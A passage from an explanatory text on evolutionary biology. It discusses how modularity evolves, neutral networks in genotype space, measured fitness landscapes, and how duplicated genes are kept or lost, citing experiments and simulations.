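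In 2007 Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon measured how many generations populations took to reach a perfect solution from random starting genomes. Switching between goals that shared subproblems made evolution faster. The speedup was larger for harder problems, growing roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal. So a problem that takes 1,000 times as long as another under a fixed goal takes only about eight times as long under switching goals.

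Kashtan and colleagues later built a simple model that shows why. It has two inputs and two outputs, and the first output is a times the first input plus b times the second. One goal requires inputs of 1 and 1 to give outputs of 1 and 1, so a + b must equal 1. The other requires inputs of 1 and −1 to give outputs of 1 and −1, so a − b must equal 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both, so the first output depends only on the first input. By the same reasoning, the second output depends only on the second input.

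The model also subtracts a small penalty from fitness, equal to ε times the sum of the squared strengths of all the links. Under the first goal alone, the best solution is a = b = 0.5, a non-modular design with half the penalty of the modular one. A population facing only that goal quickly reaches some combination with a + b = 1, then moves slowly toward the best one at a rate proportional to ε. Switching rapidly between the two goals makes this last stage much faster, by about 100 times when ε is 0.01, because each goal selects for change in a direction that the other leaves unconstrained.

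This model explains the modules better than it explains the speedup. The model population meets a fixed goal quickly and is slow only to find the most efficient way of meeting it, whereas the circuits were slow to meet the goal at all. Kashtan and colleagues compare this slow search to the long plateaus on which more complex systems wander without gaining fitness.

The modules also prepare a population for some goals it has never encountered. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, found that organisms evolved under changing goals with shared subproblems produced many potentially useful variants with few mutations, provided that new goals used the same subproblems.

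Nobody knows how common environments like this are in nature, though they are easy to imagine. A bacterium, for example, might encounter either of two sugars, with or without oxygen, and need the same few abilities in different combinations. The effect is also fragile. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), simulated hosts and parasites faced alternating targets, and their gene networks did not become more modular under any settings tried in the main model.

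The best-known evidence from real organisms comes from *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007), which compared the networks of chemical reactions in many bacteria and found more modularity in species from more variable habitats. In 2013 Kazuhiro Takemoto repeated the comparison with more complete reaction data and could not confirm the link. The original correlation may have arisen because the older data omitted many reactions.

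Changing conditions can speed up adaptation or slow it down. AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025) describes simulations across many environments in which change helped some populations reach higher fitness peaks and held others back. When experimenters switched laboratory populations between two growth conditions, adaptation sped up or slowed down depending on how often the conditions changed and which came first. These results fit the claim that shared subproblems matter, but they don't test it. A test would have to compare switching between conditions that share subproblems with equally frequent switching between conditions that don't.

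### A cost for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, proposed that modules arise because connections take resources to build and maintain. Networks with few, short connections tend to have separate clusters. Selection for fewer, shorter connections could therefore produce modules even if the environment never changed, and any benefit to later adaptation would be a side effect.

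In one set of experiments, small neural networks evolved to read a grid of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to report whether there was an object on both sides. Each network saw all 256 possible images, and its performance was the share it got right. Half of the experiments selected only for performance. The other half also selected for a lower total squared length of connections, but only a quarter of the time, because performance presumably matters more in nature. Each version had 50 trials, with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations in each.

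They measured modularity with a score called Q, the share of connections that fall within modules minus the share expected by chance. In a network with two equal modules, half the connections would fall within modules by chance, so a Q of 0.18 would mean that 68 per cent of connections do, and a Q of 0.42 would mean 92 per cent.

| Median result, unless stated | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
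|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Images classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues used only networks that had already solved the first task perfectly, so the difference is not due to a better starting score. They kept the connection cost in place after the switch, and it may have helped the networks adapt. But three generations leave little time for that, so most of the advantage probably came from the networks' existing structure.

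Several controls support the idea that the connection cost produced the modules. Replacing the cost with a random number did not have the same effect, so the result was not just due to having a second objective. Modules still evolved when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length, and when the positions of the inputs were shuffled. Making mutations that delete connections ten times as common as mutations that add them did not produce modules. The connection cost increased modularity even on a task that required combining information from all eight pixels, though by less.

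Switching between goals at the most effective rate made networks about as modular as a connection cost did under a fixed goal, and using both made them more modular still. Clune and colleagues suggest that selection for lower connection costs might create the first modules, which selection for adaptability could then extend.

A penalty on links favours tangled designs in Kashtan and colleagues' model but modular ones in Clune and colleagues' experiments, because the first penalty depends on the strength of each link and the second on the number of links. Two links of strength 0.5 incur half the penalty of one link of strength 1 when the penalty is proportional to squared strength, but twice the penalty when it is the same for every link. Explaining modularity by a penalty on links therefore requires that organisms incur it for having a connection at all, however weak.

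Extra connections clearly burden brains, since nerve fibres take up space and energy, and several studies suggest that evolution has kept their total length near the minimum. The case is weaker for gene networks. A site where a regulatory protein attaches to DNA is often about ten letters long, and adding one lengthens the human genome by about three parts in a billion. Even if fitness fell in the same proportion, selection could not act on such a small difference in a population with an effective size near 10,000. Clune and colleagues mention other possible drawbacks, such as slower responses and a lack of room for more sites near a gene. These effects could be much larger, but the researchers leave measuring them to future work.

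### Specialised cells, mutation and drift

Modules may also arise because one body has to do several things at once. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner, 2010) simulated networks of ten genes that switched one another on or off. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one pattern of active genes. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could also settle into a second pattern from different starting conditions, as the same network must in cells from two parts of a body. The two patterns matched in five genes and differed in the other five.

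Modularity (Q) rose in most of the 200 populations. In one example it rose from 0.18 to 0.39, and the five constant genes ended up in a different module from the five that changed. A link between a gene that must stay the same and one that must change tends to disturb one of them, so selection removes the link. Modularity did not rise when selection favoured only the first pattern, or when all ten genes had to change. Adding a third pattern raised modularity further. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) reports a larger effect in networks with fewer connections.

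This account largely avoids the puzzle about future benefits, because an animal needs both patterns within its own lifetime. It also fits development better than the account based on changing goals. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner point out that the genes that divide an insect's body into segments have formed a stable module across many species, and that it is hard to see what environmental changes could have kept them separate from other genes. The account applies most naturally to organisms with several cell types, or with one cell type that must work in several conditions.

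Local extinctions may also lead to modularity. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (2009) simulated circuits in neighbouring habitats whose goals shared subproblems. The circuits stayed non-modular until some populations began to die out. Modular circuits then had an advantage, because immigrants could recombine their modules and adapt quickly to the empty habitat.

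How mutations change the links in a network may also affect whether modularity evolves. Many simulations add a random amount to a link's strength, so a link that has nearly vanished soon grows stronger again. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* argues that real mutations are closer to multiplying the strength by a random factor. A weak link then stays weak for a long time, because multiplying a number near zero leaves it near zero. In this model, networks lose most of their unnecessary links, and become modular if the goal has separable parts, even without a direct penalty for having links.

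Michael Lynch, who proposed the drift barrier, argued in 2007 that biologists are too quick to assume selection shaped gene networks. Suppose a single stretch of DNA switches a gene on in both the eye and the gut. A mutation duplicates that stretch, and later mutations disable the eye function in one copy and the gut function in the other. The animal looks the same as before, but mutations can now change the gene's activity in the eye without affecting the gut. The change is slightly harmful, if anything, because there is more DNA that mutations can damage. With ten extra letters and an error rate of 10^−8 per letter, the disadvantage is about one in ten million, so drift outweighs it in any population much smaller than ten million.

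In large animals, a DNA-based connection cost is too weak for selection to act on, and the same arithmetic makes Lynch's account feasible for them. His account shows that drift could create modular control of a gene, but not that the resulting modules would match functions, because drift could also combine the controls of unrelated traits. If the modules in real organisms match functions much better than they would by chance, selection probably helped determine which ones lasted.

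### What modularity costs

The modular circuit in Kashtan and Alon's example needed 11 gates where the tangled one needed ten, and in the two-input model the modular solution incurred twice the penalty. If the environment stops changing, selection for these small advantages gradually dissolves the modules. Clune and colleagues accept that the best tangled design may outperform the best modular one, but reply that evolution often fails to find either. On the "both sides" task, they needed 110 trials to get 50 perfect networks with a penalty on connections, and 320 without one. A design whose best version is slightly worse can still be the better choice if a population is much more likely to reach that version.

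Modules can also divide an organism in the wrong places. If an animal has separate genes for its left and right legs, a mutation can lengthen one without the other, which is rarely useful. The animal would need two mutations to run faster, and the first would leave it with a limp. A gene that affects both legs could lengthen them together in one step.

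## Neutral networks and routes through many-dimensional genotype spaces

A change that takes two mutations, such as lengthening two legs controlled by separate genes, evolves much more easily if the first mutation does no harm. The population can then carry the first mutation until the second arises. The biologist John Maynard Smith argued that proteins evolve almost entirely through steps that leave them working, and explained the idea with a word game.

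In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, Maynard Smith (1970) compared protein evolution to a game in which players turn one word into another by changing one letter at a time, with a real word at every step. For example, WORD becomes GENE by way of WORE, GORE and GONE. The words represent working proteins, and the letters represent amino acids. Maynard Smith was answering Frank Salisbury, who had calculated that possible amino-acid sequences vastly outnumber all the proteins that could ever have existed on Earth, and inferred that mutation had almost no chance of producing a useful protein.

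Maynard Smith replied that evolution does not pick sequences at random from this protein space, in which neighbours differ by one amino acid. It moves from one working protein to another nearby. If a protein has N neighbours, and a fraction f of them are at least as good in some environment, working proteins form a connected network when

fN > 1

If fN, the average number of working neighbours per working protein, is below 1, most routes soon end. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, but because of the genetic code, a single-letter DNA change can reach only about 1,000 of them. At least one in 1,000 of these reachable neighbours must therefore work for routes to continue.

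Maynard Smith first reached this conclusion by assuming, as "a convinced Darwinist", that proteins had evolved by natural selection, so the condition had to hold. Later measurements support him. In the single protein where about 67 per cent of amino-acid changes were harmful, the other third were neutral or beneficial, over 300 times the required share. Working proteins can still be far rarer than one in 1,000 among random sequences, because the condition applies only to the neighbours of proteins that already work.

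### How rare viable genotypes can be

In 1997 Sergey Gavrilets and Janko Gravner derived a similar condition for whole genotypes from percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered points become connected. In the simplest version, every genotype has the same chance of being viable, whether or not its neighbours are. If each genotype has many neighbours, a giant network of viable genotypes appears once the viable share exceeds roughly one divided by the number of neighbours. With 1,000 neighbours, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent.

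| Share of genotypes that are viable | Average number of viable neighbours | Viable genotypes with no viable neighbour | Viable genotypes in the giant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 61% | practically none |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | practically none |
| 0.2% | 2 | 14% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.7% | 99% |

Even if 99.5 per cent of genotypes were lethal, single mutations could connect nearly all the viable ones. On a flat grid where each square has only four neighbours, about 59 per cent of squares must be viable before a giant network forms. Wright's picture of hills and valleys is therefore a poor guide to spaces with thousands of dimensions.

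The same calculation applies to genotypes of nearly equal fitness. If fitness values were random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, genotypes with fitness between 0.900 and 0.902 would make up 0.2 per cent of the total, and most of them would belong to one network. A population of a few hundred could drift along it, because selection barely acts on such small differences in a population of that size. This is true even on a fully random landscape, the most rugged type in Kauffman's model.

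Real genotypes are more likely to be viable if their neighbours are. This clustering helps to connect viable genotypes, but particular interactions between sites can also split a network into pieces, and both effects occur in RNA.

### Neutral networks in RNA

An RNA molecule is a string of four kinds of letter, A, C, G and U. It folds because G pairs with C, A pairs with U, and G also pairs weakly with U. Researchers often treat the sequence as the genotype and the pattern of pairs as the phenotype, because a computer can predict the most stable pattern quickly.

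The sequence GGCGAAAACGCC can fold into a hairpin with a stem of four pairs and a loop of four unpaired letters. It has 36 neighbours. All 12 changes to the loop leave the pairs intact, as do the four changes to the stem that turn a G–C pair into a G–U pair. Sixteen neighbours can therefore still form the same hairpin, though a few may fold more readily into another shape.

RNA has far more sequences than shapes. *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* gives 57 shapes for the 17 million sequences of 12 letters, and 11,218 shapes for the 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 letters. Many sequences with the same shape are neighbours, so they form neutral networks.

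In 1994 Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana and colleagues explored these networks with a folding program. They changed a sequence step by step, kept only changes that preserved its shape, and tried to move as far from the start as possible. Some paths ended at a sequence that differed from the original at every position. They also found that a modest number of mutations can turn any starting sequence into one with almost any common shape.

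However, Schuster and colleagues let both letters of a pair change in one step. With single mutations, a G–C pair can become G–U and then A–U, but it cannot become C–G without first breaking. About 330,000 sequences can form the four pairs of the hairpin, and this restriction alone divides them into 16 groups of 20,736. To move between groups, a population must either undergo a double mutation or survive for a while with a broken pair.

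*On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* describes neutral networks in models of protein folding, gene regulation and metabolism as well. Living cells provide some direct evidence. *Inferring protein fitness landscapes from laboratory evolution experiments* reports 15 rounds of mutating a mouse enzyme, dihydrofolate reductase, and selecting only working versions. The sequences moved steadily away from the original and from one another, but covered only a small part of the range found in nature.

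### Robustness and evolvability

A genotype is robust if most of its neighbours share its phenotype. Robustness seems to work against evolvability, because selection cannot act on a mutation that leaves the phenotype unchanged. If all 36 neighbours of the hairpin sequence folded into the same shape, no single mutation could produce a new one.

In 2008 Andreas Wagner resolved much of this conflict by separating the robustness of a genotype from that of a phenotype. He measured evolvability as the number of different phenotypes that single mutations can reach, whether or not they are useful. A robust genotype has few new phenotypes one mutation away. But a robust phenotype usually has a large neutral network, and different parts of the network border different phenotypes. When Wagner compared RNA shapes, the more robust ones could reach more new shapes. A population that spreads along the network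 can therefore find variants that were more than one mutation away from where it started.

Spreading along a neutral network helps a population adapt only if the phenotypes it can reach by mutation change along the way. In 2010 Jeremy Draghi and colleagues used a mathematical model to show when robustness speeds up adaptation. Suppose there are 100 alternative phenotypes and each genotype can reach five of them by mutation. A population with no neutral mutations keeps producing the same five, so it has a 95 per cent chance of lacking the one it needs. A completely robust population never produces any, so adaptation can be fastest at an intermediate level of robustness. If every genotype could reach all 100, robustness would only reduce the supply of useful mutations.

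Population size and mutation rate also affect how widely a population searches. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, compare populations in which nearly everyone has the same genotype with populations spread over many. A diverse population searches the neighbourhoods of many genotypes at once. In a uniform population, extra individuals mostly repeat the same search, and new neighbourhoods come within reach only when drift carries the whole population to another genotype.

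### More routes but rarer improvements

Adding dimensions can make helpful mutations rarer and still make dead ends less likely. Suppose a simple organism has 100 possible mutations, each with a 2 per cent chance of being helpful. On average two help, and the chance that none does is 13 per cent. If a more complex organism has 10,000 possible mutations, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being helpful, ten help on average, and the chance that none does is about one in 22,000. The complex organism almost always has a helpful mutation available, but finding one takes about 1,000 mutations, compared with 50 for the simple organism.

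This is compatible with Orr's cost of complexity, which concerns the speed of adaptation. But the number of routes grows only if the share of mutations that help falls more slowly than the number of possible mutations rises. In Fisher's model, going from 100 to 400 traits cut that share from 16 to about 2 per cent for mutations of one size, so even with four times as many possible mutations, fewer would help.

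Extra dimensions can also provide a way around a fitness valley. Suppose the three-gene bacterium that was stuck at Abc has a fourth gene, in which a neutral mutation, D, makes the mutation in the second gene slightly helpful. The population can then go from AbcD, with a fitness of 1.05, to ABcD at 1.06 and then to ABCD at 1.20.

A population will not necessarily take such a route. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulated landscapes in which allowing more variants of each gene opened more uphill paths to the highest peak, but a smaller share of all uphill paths led there. On large, fully random landscapes with four variants per site, the average peak can be reached from about 53 per cent of genotypes. Most genotypes can therefore reach a huge number of peaks, but a population climbs only one.

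Neutral networks make routes even more common. Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022), in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, studied models of RNA folding, protein folding and the assembly of protein complexes. They assigned each phenotype a random fitness, made one the fittest, and looked for paths to it on which no mutation lowered fitness. Such paths existed from almost every other phenotype. For RNA shapes that occur in living things, simulated populations could usually follow them.

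A whole neutral network has many more neighbouring phenotypes than any one genotype on it, so it is less likely to be a dead end, where every neighbouring phenotype is less fit. If a connected network borders E other phenotypes and fitness is assigned to phenotypes at random, the chance that its phenotype is fitter than all of them is 1/(E + 1). A network that borders 99 other phenotypes therefore has a 1 per cent chance of being a dead end. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* uses this relationship to predict how rugged a landscape will be.

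The result depends on how genotypes produce phenotypes. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* reports simulations of RNA evolution under ten sets of pairing rules. On average, over 80 per cent of populations reached the highest fitness under the natural rules and two of the alternatives, but fewer did under the others. Populations of biomorphs, the computer-drawn figures that Richard Dawkins designed to illustrate evolution, did much worse. In simulations that Srivastava and colleagues describe, few reached the target, even though suitable paths usually existed. About 68 per cent of walks ended on a local peak, and 32 per cent were still moving along neutral networks after a million steps.

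### Common phenotypes arrive first

Mutations produce some phenotypes more often than others. About 95 per cent of 20-letter RNA sequences fold into just 10 per cent of the possible shapes, so on average each of these common shapes has about 170 times as many sequences as each of the others. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* finds this phenotype bias in models of protein folding and protein assembly too.

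Schaper and Louis calculated that the time a phenotype takes to appear in a population is inversely proportional to how often mutations produce it. If two mutations arise in the relevant gene each generation, a phenotype produced by one mutation in 1,000 will typically appear within about 350 generations, while one produced by one mutation in a billion will take about 350 million.

High fitness cannot make up for such a large difference. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage survives drift about 2 per cent of the time, so one certain to survive would be only 50 times as likely to spread once it arose. If the fitter phenotype arose a million times less often, the less fit one would nearly always spread first. In Schaper and Louis's RNA simulations, common shapes took over populations even though much fitter, rarer shapes were accessible in principle.

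This weakens the optimistic reading of Greenbury and colleagues' results, because a path to the fittest phenotype is of little use if the population is unlikely to find it. How much this limits adaptation depends on whether rare phenotypes are better. Srivastava and colleagues cite work in which natural RNAs that do not code for proteins had structural properties close to those of randomly chosen sequences. Natural RNAs may have common shapes because those shapes are good enough for most purposes, or because evolution never found better ones.

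### Measured landscapes

Early experiments covered only a few mutations. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of five mutations in an antibiotic-resistance gene. Of the 120 shortest routes to the most resistant version, only 18 increased resistance at every step.

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues measured a much larger set. They edited nine DNA letters in the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, the target of the antibiotic trimethoprim. These letters encode three amino acids and have 262,144 possible combinations. The team grew the bacteria together in a low dose of the drug and sequenced the gene before and after to see which variants had become more common. This gave fitness values for 261,382 of the combinations.

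About 93 per cent of the variants barely worked. After removing those with no working neighbour, Papkou and colleagues analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 variants and found 514 peaks. Most of the peaks were less fit than the original gene, but 74 were much fitter and made the bacteria at least 100 times as resistant to the drug. Of a million simulated populations that started from random variants, 76.5 per cent reached one of these high peaks, after fewer than six mutations on average.

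Chemistry explains much of this success. Nearly all working variants had one of two similar amino acids at the middle position, and most of the successful populations acquired one of these in their first step. After that, almost every uphill path led to a high peak. Detours through extra dimensions played little part, so the experiment is weak evidence that populations can use them to get around valleys. About 87 per cent of the possible starting variants had an enzyme that barely worked, so many of the simulated populations began by repairing it, which few natural populations need to do.

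Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested whether the result was typical. They compared six measured landscapes, using traits such as binding strength or brightness in place of fitness where necessary. They shuffled the measured values among the variants to see how many peaks a fully random landscape would have.

| Landscape | Sites varied | Variants measured | Peaks | Peaks after shuffling |
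|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* dihydrofolate reductase | 9 | 261,382 | 4,055 | 9,342 |
| *E. coli* site that starts protein production | 9 | 197,890 | 2,388 | 8,932 |
| Yeast transfer RNA | 10 | 4,176 | 85 | 313 |
| Coronavirus spike protein | 15 | 32,739 | 135 | 2,042 |
| Sea anemone fluorescent protein | 13 | 8,192 | 75 | 589 |
| Bacterial antibody-binding protein | 4 | 149,362 | 182 | 2,012 |

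The first row lists more peaks than Papkou and colleagues reported because it includes the variants they removed. All six landscapes are smoother than random ones, with 7 to 43 per cent as many peaks. Li and Zhang found that an error in the calculation had led Papkou and colleagues to describe their landscape as about as rugged as a random one.

The share of simulated populations that reached the highest 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent. On fully random landscapes it was about 25 per cent, so some of this success requires no special structure in the landscape. The fluorescent protein's landscape had the lowest share even though it had only 13 per cent as many peaks as its shuffled version, so the number of peaks alone does not predict how well a population will do.

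DNA sites that control genes can be harder to improve. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor*, measured how strongly 17,765 versions of a site allowed a protein called TetR to switch off a nearby gene. They found 2,092 peaks, about a quarter fewer than on shuffled landscapes. Only 58 of these, about 3 per cent, were stronger than the natural site. About 20 per cent of simulated populations reached one of the 58, far more than their share of the peaks, but most populations got stuck lower down. On average, the team had data for only a third of each version's neighbours, so some apparent peaks probably have a stronger, unmeasured neighbour.

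Successful designs can also be hard to reach from one another. *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution* compares two highly improved enzymes that descend from the same ancestor and differ by 29 mutations. Most mixtures of the two worked much worse than either, and tests of 208 variants found no good route between them. But 29 differences allow more than 500 million mixtures, so a narrow route could easily have been missed.

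### From a few sites to a whole genome

The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, so the nine that Papkou and colleagues varied make up about 0.0002 per cent of it. Each variant had at most 27 neighbours in the experiment, compared with about 14 million in the whole genome. A variant that is fitter than those 27 may not be a peak once mutations elsewhere are possible. Changes in other genes could also alter the height of every peak in the survey. The same problem applies to *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, which covers more than 30,000 binding sites for each of three proteins, because each site is a short stretch of DNA.

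Suppose a genome had 100 stretches like the one in the dihydrofolate reductase gene, and each evolved independently with a 76.5 per cent chance of reaching a high peak. All 100 would reach high peaks only about once in 430 billion attempts, so the population would almost never find the best genome. But on average about 76 of the 100 would reach one, and that proportion would be the same in a genome with 10,000 stretches. The peaks in Kauffman's model also stay high in large genomes if each gene interacts with only a few others.

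If the stretches affected one another strongly, improving one could remove the uphill routes in another, and the average result might get worse as the genome grew. Experimenters cannot detect this by surveying a single stretch, but they could look for it by varying sites in two genes together and checking whether the version of one gene changes which peaks are accessible in the other.

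## Gene duplication as a way to add parts safely

Changing a gene that an organism depends on is risky, because a mutation that gives its protein a new ability may spoil the old one. A spare copy reduces that risk. Errors in copying DNA sometimes duplicate a whole gene, and in 1970 the geneticist Susumu Ohno proposed that new genes arise this way. While one copy keeps doing the original job, the other can collect what Ohno called "formerly forbidden mutations" (quoted in Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025, *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*), some of which might give it a new function.

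### Why most spare copies fail

The same freedom lets harmful mutations accumulate in the spare copy. If mutations that disable a gene are 100 times as common as those that give it a new use, the spare copy has only about a 1 per cent chance of gaining a new use before it is disabled. Biologists call this problem Ohno's dilemma.

Lynch and Conery (2000), in *The evolutionary fate and consequences of duplicate genes*, used the genomes of several animals, plants and fungi to estimate how often duplicate genes arise and how long they last. They estimated a rate of about 0.01 duplications per gene per million years, and concluded that mutation silences the vast majority of duplicates within a few million years. In a species with 20,000 genes, that rate would produce 200 duplicates every million years. Duplicates have an average half-life of around 4 million years, so if the rate of loss stayed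 constant, about six of those 200 would last for 20 million years. Over long periods, the survivors could still add many genes.

Mihajlovic and colleagues tested Ohno's idea in *E. coli*, using a gene for a protein that glows both green and blue. Some cells had two working copies of the gene, and the others had one working copy and one disabled copy. The two copies faced in opposite directions, which stopped the bacteria from gaining or losing copies. In each of five rounds, the researchers introduced about two amino-acid changes per gene and kept the cells that glowed most brightly in the chosen colour. By the third round, they kept only one cell in 10,000.

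The spare copy gave the protection that Ohno expected. Under selection for green light, the first round of mutation stopped 74 per cent of single-copy cells from glowing, compared with 59 per cent of two-copy cells. But the protection did not last. After one round, 38 per cent of cells in the two-copy populations had an inactive copy, and after four rounds 81 per cent did.

A second copy of the gene did not make the protein improve faster. The two-copy cells glowed more brightly throughout, but they started about 1.5 times as bright, and the brightness of the single-copy cells grew by at least as large a factor. When the researchers selected for green and blue at once, they found no cells in which one copy had specialised in each colour.

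This is good evidence for Ohno's dilemma, although the task may have been too easy to show the benefit of a spare copy. Single mutations could make the protein much greener, so populations with one copy also acquired them quickly. A spare copy should help more when an improvement needs several mutations together. There was a hint of this in the results, as one helpful pair of mutations was present in more than 1 per cent of the population a round earlier when there were two copies.

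### Dividing the old job

A spare copy can also survive without acquiring a new function. In 1999 Allan Force, Michael Lynch and colleagues proposed that each copy might lose a different part of the original gene's role, so the organism would need both. *Analysis of a mechanistic Markov model for gene duplicates evolving under subfunctionalization* models this process, called subfunctionalization, as competing with the complete loss of one copy.

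The process resembles Lynch's account of modular gene control, except that duplication copies the whole gene, including its separate switches for the eye and the gut. Once a mutation breaks the eye switch in the first copy, the animal needs the second. If the next mutation to spread breaks the second copy's gut switch, the animal needs both copies. If it instead breaks the first copy's gut switch or its protein-coding part, the first copy is useless and will decay.

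If mutations break each of a gene's two switches and its coding part equally often, the first harmless mutation hits a switch two times in three, and the next one then makes both copies necessary one time in three. The chance of keeping both copies is therefore 22 per cent. It rises to 53 per cent with four switches, so genes that already have many separate roles are more likely to keep their duplicates. If mutations disable the coding part ten times as often as each switch, the chance falls to about 1 per cent with two switches and 6 per cent with four.

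Subfunctionalization seems to be common. *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain* compares which brain cell types use each copy of duplicated genes in four vertebrates. It attributes about 78 per cent of the changes to subfunctionalization and 21 per cent to new functions. These figures may overstate subfunctionalization, because the study counts a use as ancestral if it occurs in at least three of the four species. A new use that arose soon after duplication, before the species separated, would therefore look ancestral.

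Dividing a gene's job between its two copies, called subfunctionalization, does not improve how the job is done at first, but it preserves both copies, which selection can then improve separately. In *Subfunctionalization of duplicated genes as a transition state to neofunctionalization*, Rastogi and Liberles (2005) simulated genes whose proteins could bind two molecules but not a third. Their results suggest that subfunctionalization is often a step toward a new function.

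### When the new function comes first

In the innovation-amplification-divergence model, a gene's new activity appears before the gene is duplicated, which avoids Ohno's dilemma. Many enzymes weakly speed up reactions other than their main one. Such a side activity may be useless until the environment changes, for example when a bacterium encounters a new poison that the enzyme can slowly break down. Extra copies of the gene then help immediately by increasing the amount of enzyme, so selection keeps them. More copies also make it more likely that a mutation will improve the side activity. Once one copy does the new job well, the cell can lose the surplus copies and keep two specialised genes.

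In *Real-Time Evolution of New Genes by Innovation, Amplification, and Divergence* (2012), Joakim Näsvall, Dan Andersson and colleagues observed this sequence in *Salmonella*. They started with a gene whose enzyme could weakly perform one step in making the amino acid histidine and another in making tryptophan. They then grew the bacteria without either amino acid. According to Uppsala University's *Evolution of new genes in the laboratory in real time* (2012), the bacteria accumulated up to 20 copies of the gene. Mutations then made some copies better at one task, some better at the other, and a few better at both. The process took fewer than 3,000 generations, or about a year.

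Two copies were valuable here because the tasks conflict. *Mutational Pathways and Trade-Offs Between HisA and TrpF Functions* (Lundin, Näsvall and Andersson, 2020) lists 16 single mutations that let the ordinary histidine enzyme perform the tryptophan step, 13 of which abolish its original activity. After three more rounds of selection for better performance at the tryptophan step alone, every lineage had lost the original activity.

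Näsvall and Abdalaal (2026), in *Experimental evolution reveals bifunctional genetic solutions to loss of trpF*, used a more natural starting point and got a different result. They deleted the *Salmonella* gene for the tryptophan step but left the rest of the pathway unaltered, then grew 56 populations with a small amount of tryptophan, which ran out in each cycle. Thirty-four populations evolved the ability to keep growing afterwards, and in 32 of these the researchers traced it to mutations in the histidine gene or in another tryptophan gene, *trpA*. Only one of the populations whose genomes they sequenced had extra copies of one of these genes. It had about eight copies, all with the same mutations.

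In most cases, then, one gene took on a second job without duplication. Of the ten altered versions of *trpA* tested, six did their original job as well as before. However, these populations evolved for only 85 to 430 generations, which left little time for copies to specialise. The periods with tryptophan may also have allowed bacteria to lose duplicates that helped only when it ran out. The 2012 experiment had favoured duplication by putting the gene where extra copies form easily. Together, the experiments suggest that duplication matters most when a single gene cannot do both jobs well and the need for both persists.

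### Duplicating a whole genome

Duplicating a single gene can upset the balance between proteins that work together. Duplicating the whole genome preserves that balance, and Genome Biology's *Duplicate and die* (2000) suggests this may help more copies survive. Most still eventually disappear. An ancestor of baker's yeast duplicated its genome about 100 million years ago. *Expression Dynamics and Genetic Compensation of Cell Cycle Paralogues in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that its descendants have lost about 90 per cent of the duplicates, and that about 70 per cent of 457 surviving pairs have not diverged strongly from the matching genes in a related yeast.

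Yeast therefore usually kept both copies of a gene for reasons other than a dramatic new function. In some pairs, the copies compensate for each other's loss. In others, *PARPAL* notes, one protein depends on the other to work, often because the two physically join. Such a pair gives the cell no backup, since losing either gene does harm.

In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) selected for larger clusters in yeast that grows in clusters. Within 50 days, the yeast had gone from two sets of chromosomes to four. Genomes with four sets are unstable, yet all ten populations still had the extra sets after 1,000 days, or nearly 5,000 generations. The extra sets lasted because they helped immediately, since cells with four sets are larger and form larger clusters. As in the *Salmonella* experiment of 2012, selection preserved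 the extra DNA before any copy had acquired a new function.

### Adding only the genes that help

If selection determines which new genes an organism keeps, it may also influence how easily the organism can improve later. Altenberg showed how this can happen in 1994, with simulations that reached unusually high fitness peaks by adding genes to the NK model one at a time. Fitness was the average of 31 components, each between 0 and 1. Each new gene affected between one and all 31 components, chosen at random, and gave each affected component a new random value. If the gene lowered fitness, Altenberg discarded it and tried another. Otherwise he kept it, and the genome climbed to the nearest peak by single mutations. He repeated this until the genome had 31 genes.

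The first genes affected about 16 components on average, but the average for later genes fell toward one. It fell because the components had become well adapted, so a new gene that changed many of them was unlikely to raise fitness. If every component were at 0.89, a new gene that affected one component would raise fitness 11 per cent of the time. A gene that affected four would do so about once in 640 attempts, and one that affected 16 about once in 2.5 billion. Selection therefore produced low pleiotropy by rejecting genes that disrupted too much. When Altenberg left out this selection step, fitness rose little once several genes affected each component.

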